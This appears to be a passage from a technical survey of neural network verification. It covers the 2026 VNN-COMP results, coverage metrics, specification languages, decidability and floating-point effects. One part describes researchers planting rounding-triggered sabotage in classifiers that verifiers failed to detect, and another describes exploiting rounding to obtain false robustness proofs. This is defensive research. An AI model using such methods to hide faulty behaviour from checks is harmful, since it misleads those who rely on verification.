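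The undecided images also make it hard to compare networks. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has a proved robustness of 60%, against 66% for the standard network. But if all the wide network's undecided images are robust, its true robustness is almost 75%, more than the standard network could reach. Kaulen argues that verification is therefore becoming a bottleneck for research on robust training.

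### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into a benchmark. In July 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others were scored in proportion.

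α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. It combines linear bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxation. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 instances, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. PyRAT relies on zonotopes, while NeuralSAT applies a technique from SMT solvers that uses each contradictory case to rule out others.

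Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote most of the code. Vibecheck combines intervals, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a fast branch-and-bound search. It had no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN had one. Bak's group also entered nnenum, which builds on the path enumeration described in the previous section, and it came eleventh.

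The ninth-placed tool, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program by Kaulen. It first searches for a violation by following the slope of the output, then computes linear bounds once for the whole input set, without splitting. The table gives the share of instances that the top two tools and this baseline solved on fifteen of the benchmarks. A dash means the organisers list no result for the baseline.

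| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Malware detectors | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
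| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% | 94.8% | 13.4% |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | – |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | – |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 24.6% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | – |
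| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% |
| Three training methods (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | – |
| Kaulen's robust classifiers | not listed | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 18.3% |
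| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | – |

Both leading tools solved every instance in seven further benchmarks, including the one from ReluSplitter. In the other two, α,β-CROWN solved 92% of instances for a simplified object detector and 98% for a set of networks with hidden violations.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the total, but 1,007 of these were violations. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). So for most true properties in the competition, one set of linear bounds was not enough, and the better tools needed tighter bounds or splits. On the malware detectors, however, which had up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. It did this without any splits, so the number of paths did not affect those proofs.

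The people who proposed the benchmarks selected the instances, so the shares don't measure how often verification succeeds in general. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed most images that simple linear bounds could verify. The 60 instances from Kaulen's classifiers include 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. This selection partly explains why transformers with about 70,000 parameters appear harder to verify than a network with 138 million.

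Tools also report that a property holds without giving a proof that others can check. The rules require evidence only for violations, so a tool that falsely claims safety loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most instances with known violations. ACT also had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

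The logical formulas are the closest match to the worst-case theorems. They are random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer, much like those in the fifth section. Four tools solved all 100 formulas within about 100 seconds each. This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst formulas rather than random ones.

Three tools also solved all 186 instances for the aircraft networks in under two minutes each. The instances included property 7, for which path enumeration went through hundreds of millions of paths before finding a violation.

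### Small neighbourhoods of single images

VGGNet16 classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, taking at most about 20 minutes for each. This seems possible despite exponential growth because each property covers only one photograph and slightly altered versions of it. Some properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values.

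Altering one pixel affects few neurons in the first layer. Each neuron there takes input from a three-by-three square of pixels, so the altered pixel affects neurons at only nine positions. With 64 neurons at each position, at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons can change. The rest have constant values, so they are stable. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers.

If all the values may change a little, more neurons can switch, but the input set is still tiny. Suppose each value may move by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction. The neighbourhood then covers at most 2/255 of the range in each of 150,528 dimensions, which is one part in a number with some 317,000 digits of all possible images. A proof for one photograph does not extend to another outside the neighbourhood, even of the same object, and no one could cover the space of images with neighbourhoods of this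 size.

The seven-neuron network has the same pattern on a small scale. If a and b each lie between −r and r, intervals limit the total of the first layer to 12r and linear bounds limit it to 6r, while the true maximum is 4r. Neuron k1 is off as long as the total stays below 2. So intervals prove that the output is constantly 0 for r up to 1/6, and linear bounds prove it for r up to 1/3, in one pass without splits. The output in fact stays at 0 until r = 1/2. For larger r, k1 is unstable, and the gap of 2r between the linear bound and the true maximum keeps growing.

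The neighbourhoods in other image benchmarks are small too. In MetaRoom, the properties cover what a camera sees when it moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around 0.00025 degrees.

A few benchmarks cover a network's entire working range. The properties in *cersyve*, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, must hold in every state the system can be in, and three tools solved all twelve instances. The benchmark's networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark covers a whole square of inputs for networks with up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 instances. Those networks have only two inputs and a lattice structure for which fast algorithms already existed.

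## What ordinary programs offer an analyst and networks do not

Ordinary programs can have as many paths as neural networks. Suppose a program reads an order form with 300 fields and fills any gaps with zeros:

```
if f1 is missing: f1 = 0
if f2 is missing: f2 = 0
...
if f300 is missing: f300 = 0
```

This program has 2³⁰⁰ paths, but to prove that no field is missing at the end, we only have to check each line once, because no line affects another. According to its developers, the analyser Astrée proved in 2003 that a much larger program, the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of C, contained no divisions by zero, array overruns or similar errors. The number of paths alone therefore can't explain why networks are hard to analyse.

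The ReLU step of a layer with 300 neurons is almost the same program, with "is missing" replaced by "< 0". Again, 300 small checks prove that no value is negative afterwards. The difficulty starts with the next statement, where each neuron of the following layer computes its own weighted sum of all 300 values and tests it, so combinations of branches now matter. Analysts of ordinary code have several ways to avoid working through these combinations, but most are much less effective on a trained network.

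### Slicing

Slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, removes the parts of a program that cannot affect a chosen result. It works backwards from the result and keeps only the statements and tests that the result depends on. For example:

```
total = price * quantity
shipping = 5
if express: shipping = 20
if gift: message = "Happy birthday"
due = total + shipping
```

To check the amount due, we can delete the line about gifts, which halves the number of paths. Deleting fifty such lines would divide that number by 2⁵⁰.

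In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weighted sum includes a term for every neuron in the previous layer. A slice can leave out a term only if its weight is exactly zero, which almost never happens after ordinary training.

If we only need the score for 7 from the first section's digit classifier, which has 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons, we can delete the nine other scores and 99 of the network's 8,180 parameters. All thirty "if" statements remain, so there are still about a billion combinations of branches. We can delete more when analysing a neuron in an early convolutional layer, because it depends on only a small patch of the image. But with three-by-three patches, a neuron in the tenth layer depends on a 21-by-21 square of pixels, and the final scores usually depend on the whole image.

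Slicing does work for a single input, because a neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later neurons, as *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out. At (10, 2), the seven-neuron network from the second section has only h1, h2, k1 and k2 on, so we can delete the other three neurons. At (−10, 2), however, we have to keep h3, h4, k1 and k3, so the two slices together include all seven neurons.

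Pei and colleagues measured this overlap in a digit classifier with 268 neurons. An image activated about 84 of them on average. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. A slice valid for one digit may therefore omit neurons that matter for another.

### Summaries

Programmers divide their code into functions, and an analyst can summarise each function once. The summary of a sorting function might be "returns the same items in increasing order". The analyst can use this summary wherever the program calls the function, without looking at its code again. This saves work if the summary is much simpler than the code and the program calls the function from many places.

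A layer usually meets neither condition. The network calls it only once per input. An exact summary of a layer with n ReLUs may have to list 2ⁿ cases. A short summary, such as lower and upper bounds for each neuron, is a relaxation and loses information.

Summarising a whole network can be worthwhile if a larger program calls the network repeatedly. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for example, listed the pieces of a controller once and reused the list at every control step. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, analysed a C program that calls a network to steer a vehicle across a grid with obstacles, for up to 50 moves. If the analyser assumes the network may return any answer, it cannot rule out a crash.

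In this method, the program analyser works out which inputs the network can receive, a network analyser computes bounds on its outputs for those inputs, and the program analyser continues with these bounds. For most starting positions on one map, the method proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal without crashing, even when random noise sometimes overrides the network.

The possible moves are numbered from 0 to 7. If the network can return only 1 or 7, a summary that uses a single interval also allows the five moves in between, and one of those may cause a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore used combinations of intervals.

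### Invariants and names

An invariant is a statement that is true whenever the program reaches a given line, such as "the index is smaller than the length of the list". Programmers rely on such facts when they write code, and often record them in comments, checks or variable names. An analyst can then try to prove a recorded invariant, which is usually easier than discovering one.

Networks have invariants too. In Bollig's network for the maximum, h2 − h3 always equals x₂ after the three "if" statements. In the seven-neuron network, h1 and h3 are never both positive. These facts are easy to see because people chose simple weights for both examples. Training leaves no record of such facts, and a neuron is identified only by its layer and position. Pei and colleagues illustrate their method with neurons labelled "nose" and "red", but add that one can't always match a neuron to a feature. Interpretability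 researchers have recovered some hidden structure after training.

If an analyser cannot handle a piece of code, a programmer can also rewrite it, for example by adding a check that an index is in range. The closest equivalent for a network is to train it with interval bounds. This can make proofs easier but lowers accuracy somewhat, as it did for Kaulen's classifiers.

### Merging paths

After an "if", the analysis can merge its two copies of the program's state into one. On the order form, both outcomes of the first line leave f1 filled in, so one copy that records this fact is enough. With merging after every "if", the work grows in proportion to the number of lines instead of doubling with each line.

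In the seven-neuron network, the copies differ in ways that affect later steps. The sum for k1 is 2a − 2, 4b − 2, −4b − 2 or −2a − 2, depending on the wedge. We could combine these into one formula with conditions, but the solver would then have to work through the cases. Or we could keep only the bounds on the sum, which is again a relaxation.

Loose bounds on values are often enough for analysing ordinary code because the questions are less demanding. Proving that an array access is safe, for example, requires knowing only that the index lies within the array. Questions about a classifier usually concern which of two scores is larger, and each score is a sum of many terms. Small errors in the terms can add up to more than the difference between the scores. When that difference is large, loose bounds are enough for networks too, as they were for most of the malware detectors in the 2026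 competition.

An analyst can also run a verifier for ordinary software directly on the network's code. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report that existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of such code, and that automated testing is currently more effective, although it cannot prove correctness.

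### Measuring how much the tests cover

Software testers often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. Line coverage is nearly useless for networks, however. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks and reached 100% line coverage in every case.

They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. With outputs scaled between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

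The tool DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. It changes an input step by step so that one network disagrees with the others and a previously inactive neuron becomes active. Disagreement suggests an error, so nobody has to label the new input. The tool found thousands of errors, on average one per second for each network on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a photograph of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

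To see what the coverage goal contributed, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without it on 2,000 digit images, three times each. The goal raised coverage by only a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but the new images differed 7% to 30% more from the originals. Pei and colleagues consider this variety more useful than a larger number of errors with the same cause.

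High neuron coverage is sometimes very easy to reach. In the seven-neuron network, the inputs (10, 2) and (−10, 2) together activate every neuron, which gives 100% coverage at a threshold of 0, but they follow only two of the thirteen paths. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and reports that there were still faults to find after coverage reached 100%.

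Stricter coverage criteria take account of how neurons affect one another. For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a warning sounds when an aircraft is both low and descending, one test makes both conditions true, and two more tests each make a different condition false.

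Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, which defines four criteria, and their tool DeepConcolic generates tests for them. The simplest criterion, sign-sign coverage, looks at pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if both neurons switch on or off between the tests while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays on or off as before. The other three criteria replace one or both switches with other kinds of change in the neurons' values. The conference version (2019) reports that the generated tests exposed undesired behaviour in networks for handwritten digits and photographs.

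Some pairs are impossible to cover. The seven-neuron network has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs between its two layers, but h1 and h3 always switch together, and so do h2 and h4. No two tests can cover any of the 12 pairs unless an input lies exactly on a line between the wedges. So a low score may reflect the network's structure rather than poor testing.

### Does coverage find faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage is associated with better tests. They used eight networks, which classify digits, classify photographs or predict steering angles, and two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image until the network makes a mistake. They added a term to each attack's objective to even out the activity of the neurons in a layer, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the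 strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then measured three qualities of the suites: how often the attacks succeeded, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each quality. For attack success, they used eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds. For naturalness, they left out the four networks that classify digits but used two measures of how realistic the images were. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

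| Quality | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. Before the attacks, it averaged 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

The experiment is better evidence against deliberately raising coverage than against measuring it. Average attack success fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with the term at its strongest, but a search with two goals will often do worse on each. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation. They also cite research that had found ordinary code coverage a poor guide to faults before anyone applied coverage to networks.

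Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the tests. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided tests with attacks that follow the slope of the network's output. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison on nine networks and four datasets. The attacks found more defects, and retraining on the coverage-guided tests improved the networks no more than retraining on the attacks.

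Supporters of coverage have kept developing it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six measures, including neuron coverage and MC/DC, to help developers judge whether they have tested enough. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold. It measures how widely the outputs of neurons in a layer vary over the tests, and how they vary together. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier criteria.

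Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite tests at least as much. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that do not raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5, but if they come last, the method ignores them and the score stays at 100.

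In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues question the evidence for NLC because Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test suite must have higher coverage.

### What should the network do?

A test or a proof needs a statement of what the program should do. Such a statement is easy to write for a sorting function, but nobody can write one that specifies which arrays of pixels show a cat. Mangal, Nori and Orso observe in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks precisely where they have no logical specification, only examples of inputs and outputs.

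Researchers therefore often check robustness instead. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x₀ if, for every x,

‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants. This formula doesn't mention cats, and it doesn't require the answer to be right. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly robust. And if ε is so large that the neighbourhood of a cat picture includes a picture of a dog, a correct classifier has to violate the property.

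Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. But according to Cordeiro and colleagues, in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set. The usual substitute is a small neighbourhood around each training example.

Some networks do have a more direct specification. Engineers could state properties of the aircraft networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and because a table already gave the desired advice.

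Mangal and colleagues suggest requiring that a property hold with high probability over the inputs that actually occur. A network that fails only on extremely unlikely inputs might then count as correct. One counterexample would no longer prove the network incorrect, and a proof for all inputs would be unnecessary. Estimating the probability of a rare failure may take a huge number of samples, so they propose using symbolic execution and similar methods to reduce that number. The approach also relies on the available data, because the distribution of real inputs is usually unknown.

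### A language for properties

Analysts also need a way to express the property they want to prove. Most verification tools read properties written in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues list several faults in its first version. A property could refer to only one network at a time, and could not refer to hidden neurons or a dataset. The language had no variables for whole images, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. It also had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning.

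*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) addresses most of these faults. The new version has a formally defined grammar and meaning, and Roy and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to check that the definitions are consistent. A query can refer to hidden neurons and to several networks, and can state that two networks are identical or have the same structure with different weights. A solver can then reuse the bounds it computed for one network when it analyses the other.

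For example, apart from a line with the version number, this query asks whether raising a network's only input can ever lower its output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The solver looks for inputs A and C that satisfy both assertions. If none exist, the output never falls as the input rises.

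Every query checks whether some input satisfies all the assertions. A single query therefore cannot directly express the backdoor question from the fifth section, which is whether some patch works on every image. The language also has no command for loading a dataset. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, can load one and then produce the queries for a solver.

According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The tools could read most of these and used the old version for the rest.

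### Decidable in principle

In one respect, ReLU networks are much easier to analyse than ordinary programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does.

No tool can always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input. For any program P that takes no input, we could write a second program that ignores its own input, runs P, discards the result and returns 0. The second program returns 0 for every input exactly when P eventually stops. A tool that could always decide the property could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

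A ReLU network always stops after a fixed number of operations. It has finitely many paths, each with linear conditions and an affine result, so a linear-programming solver can decide any property made of linear inequalities by checking the paths one at a time. Even the backdoor question is decidable for a ReLU network, because Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists".

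But a decision procedure may take too long to be useful. At a thousand paths per second, checking all combinations for the digit classifier with thirty hidden neurons would take less than two weeks. Checking a layer of 300 neurons in which every combination is feasible would take more than 10⁷⁹ years.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct answer for every program, but a tool can still succeed on many programs if it can leave others undecided. Astrée, the tool behind the Airbus proof, can raise false alarms about safe programs, but its developers adapted it to this kind of flight-control software until none remained.

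## Other arithmetic and other kinds of layer

The decision procedures for ReLU networks assume exact arithmetic and piecewise linear functions. But computers round numbers, and many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Only some parts of the argument depend on these assumptions.

### Removing the branches

A ReLU does not need an "if". The C code in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* computes it with one function call, fmaxf(x, 0.0f), which returns the larger of x and 0. We can write the 20-fold sawtooth from the third section in the same way:

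```
t1  = 2*max(0, x)   - 4*max(0, x - 1/2)
t2  = 2*max(0, t1)  - 4*max(0, t1 - 1/2)
...
t20 = 2*max(0, t19) - 4*max(0, t19 - 1/2)
return t20
```

This function had over a million feasible paths with "if" statements and now has only one, with the path condition "true", but the result is a formula with forty nested maxima. If we substitute each line into the next, x appears 2²⁰ times. Keeping the intermediate names avoids this growth, and Wurm points out that any ReLU network has a logical description proportional in size to the network. But to find out whether t20 can equal 1/3, a solver still has to make the same choices as the "if" statements, by working out which argument of each maximum is larger.

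There are now fewer paths, but the formula is harder to solve. This can help in practice, because a solver may settle many choices at once. For example, MathSAT checked a property of the network with 38 ReLUs in much less time than it took to list the paths. The worst-case theorems still apply, because they concern the function, however it is written.

Smooth functions remove the linear pieces as well. Suppose we replace each ReLU with

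log(1 + e^(1000x)) / 1000,

which never differs from max(0, x) by more than 0.0007. The program again has one path, and no part of its function is exactly affine. Symbolic execution returns the network's own formula, which tells us nothing new. Yet the outputs are almost the same as before, so a property that holds or fails by a clear margin is no easier to check. The exponential count in the argument's second premise is therefore specific to piecewise linear networks, but the conclusion that networks are hard to analyse is not.

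### Rounding

Most machine-learning software stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it has no room for odd numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Consider a neuron whose sum is

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 1/2.

If the computer adds the terms from left to right, the running total is 16,777,216, then 0, then −1/2, so the neuron is off. If it subtracts the large number before it adds the 1, the total is 0, then 1, then 1/2, so the neuron is on. The order of addition changes the sign of the sum and the path through the network.

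Rounding can also break properties of a single function. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case where it decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

Few trained networks have weights in the millions, and typical rounding errors are tiny. They matter when an output is very close to the limit that a property sets. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases on purpose. They used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, and proceeded in three steps:

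1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted image with nearly the smallest margin between the correct class and the next best.
3. They changed that image's pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, and kept the changes that reduced the margin.

They tried this on 32 images of digits and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted image that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate method, failed most often, on 7 digits and 25 CIFAR-10 images. In a related test, they changed one pixel's value by at most a millionth. No ReLU switched, so the exact output would have been affine, but the computed output jumped irregularly.

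The darkened images are artificial, and looser methods were harder to get false proofs from. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, because its looseness served as a safety margin. That margin was not guaranteed, however, and Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof. CROWN merges neurons that are always on into the next layer, which is valid in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the merged layer can give slightly different results from the two original layers.

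### The machine that runs the network

A tool can handle its own rounding errors correctly and still prove bounds only on a network's exact output, not on what the deployed network computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) draws this distinction. A graphics processor adds many terms in parallel, and the order of addition may depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

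To show the consequences, they hid neurons like the one above in digit classifiers, so that a certain precision or order of addition would trigger wrong answers. One of these networks, run in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it classified images ten at a time but 0.11% accurate one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tried ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of attack. All ten detected the easiest attack but missed the one based on precision and the hardest one based on order. This last attack never triggered in the eight environments they tested, so missing it is less serious. The networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a proof about its exact version.

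Interval bounds are reliable for a deterministic machine if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and with the same rounding as the deployed program. If the order can vary, the verifier must account for the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find.

The verification competition had to decide what counts as a counterexample under rounding. Earlier editions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, this meant that one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers were acceptable. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on that input using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software.

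If the computed output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that claimed a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that claimed a proof were not penalised. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but a different machine might give different verdicts.

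### Software verifiers on network code

Verifiers for ordinary programs can model each rounding step, so they could in principle check the code that actually runs. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested them in *NeuroCodeBench* on 607 properties of 32 networks written in plain C, and they struggled. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents a larger version with 912 problems whose answers are meant to be known in advance. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

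| Code to check | Problems | Right, on average | Wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Encoded logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks (error correction) | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
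| Control tasks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability estimates | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The verifier CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which alternates between symbolic execution and SMT solving, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. It solved all the logical formulas with five variables and some with eight, but none with 13 or more. The best tools in the 2026 competition, which do not model the rounding of the deployed code, handled up to 100 variables.

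The networks that approximate a polynomial have a single input, so their developers could find the right answers by running each network on all of the roughly 2.15 billion 32-bit numbers between −2 and 3. ESBMC solved only six of these 96 problems in the time allowed. Exhaustive testing is possible because rounding leaves finitely many inputs, but each additional input multiplies the number of cases by up to four billion.

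The C programs are hard to verify partly because they call library functions such as the exponential, which many verifiers do not fully support. Supplying code for these functions removed many of CBMC's wrong answers but added hardly any right ones. ESBMC gave ten wrong answers in its 2025 version and none in its 2026 version, but the number of problems it solved fell from 231 to 114.

### Does rounding make the problem harder in theory?

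Researchers often cite a theorem from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), by Henzinger and colleagues, as evidence that rounding makes verification harder. A quantized network stores its numbers with a fixed, usually small, number of bits. According to the theorem, verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

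Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that this reading is wrong. The theorem allows properties that refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. It also treats the number format as a separate part of the problem. With ordinary linear properties, finding a violation remains NP-complete, as it is for exact numbers:

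| Number format | Linear properties | Properties of single bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network already rounded to the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format given separately, exponent size constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

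For an already rounded network, the violating input itself can serve as the short certificate, because it has a fixed number of digits.

A separate format matters because its description can be very short. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but may specify inputs that are a million bits long. For fixed-point numbers, the proof uses a machine that reads all the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time and stores only the carries, not the long numbers. Floating-point addition first has to shift one number to line it up with the other, and the machine may have to store all the bits in between. The last row therefore has only the weaker upper limit NEXPTIME, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time.

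Formats in use have 8, 16 or 32 bits, so this blow-up does not arise. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that tools for rounded networks are feasible without extra computation in this theoretical sense. The results for software verifiers show that current tools are far from achieving this. Coarse rounding can even help verification. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations and weights to multiples of fixed step sizes, chosen so that the smallest step in a product is more than twice the largest rounding error. Rounding each result to the nearest step then removes the error, so the verifier's calculations match those of the deployed network.

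### Smooth activation functions

Linear bounds also work for smooth functions, but splitting does not make them exact. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) verifies networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form. This form describes a polynomial on an interval by a short list of coefficients, and the polynomial's values there lie between the smallest and largest coefficients.

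On the interval from −1 to 1, the Bernstein coefficients of x² are 1, −1 and 1. They give bounds of −1 and 1, although the true minimum is 0. Splitting the interval at 0 gives coefficients of 1, 0, 0 on the left and 0, 0, 1 on the right, and both lists give the exact range from 0 to 1.

For linear bounds, Albool and Shoukry draw a line through the curve's two end points and shift it up and down until it clears all the coefficients. On the interval from 0 to 1, this gives

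x − 1/2 ≤ x² ≤ x.

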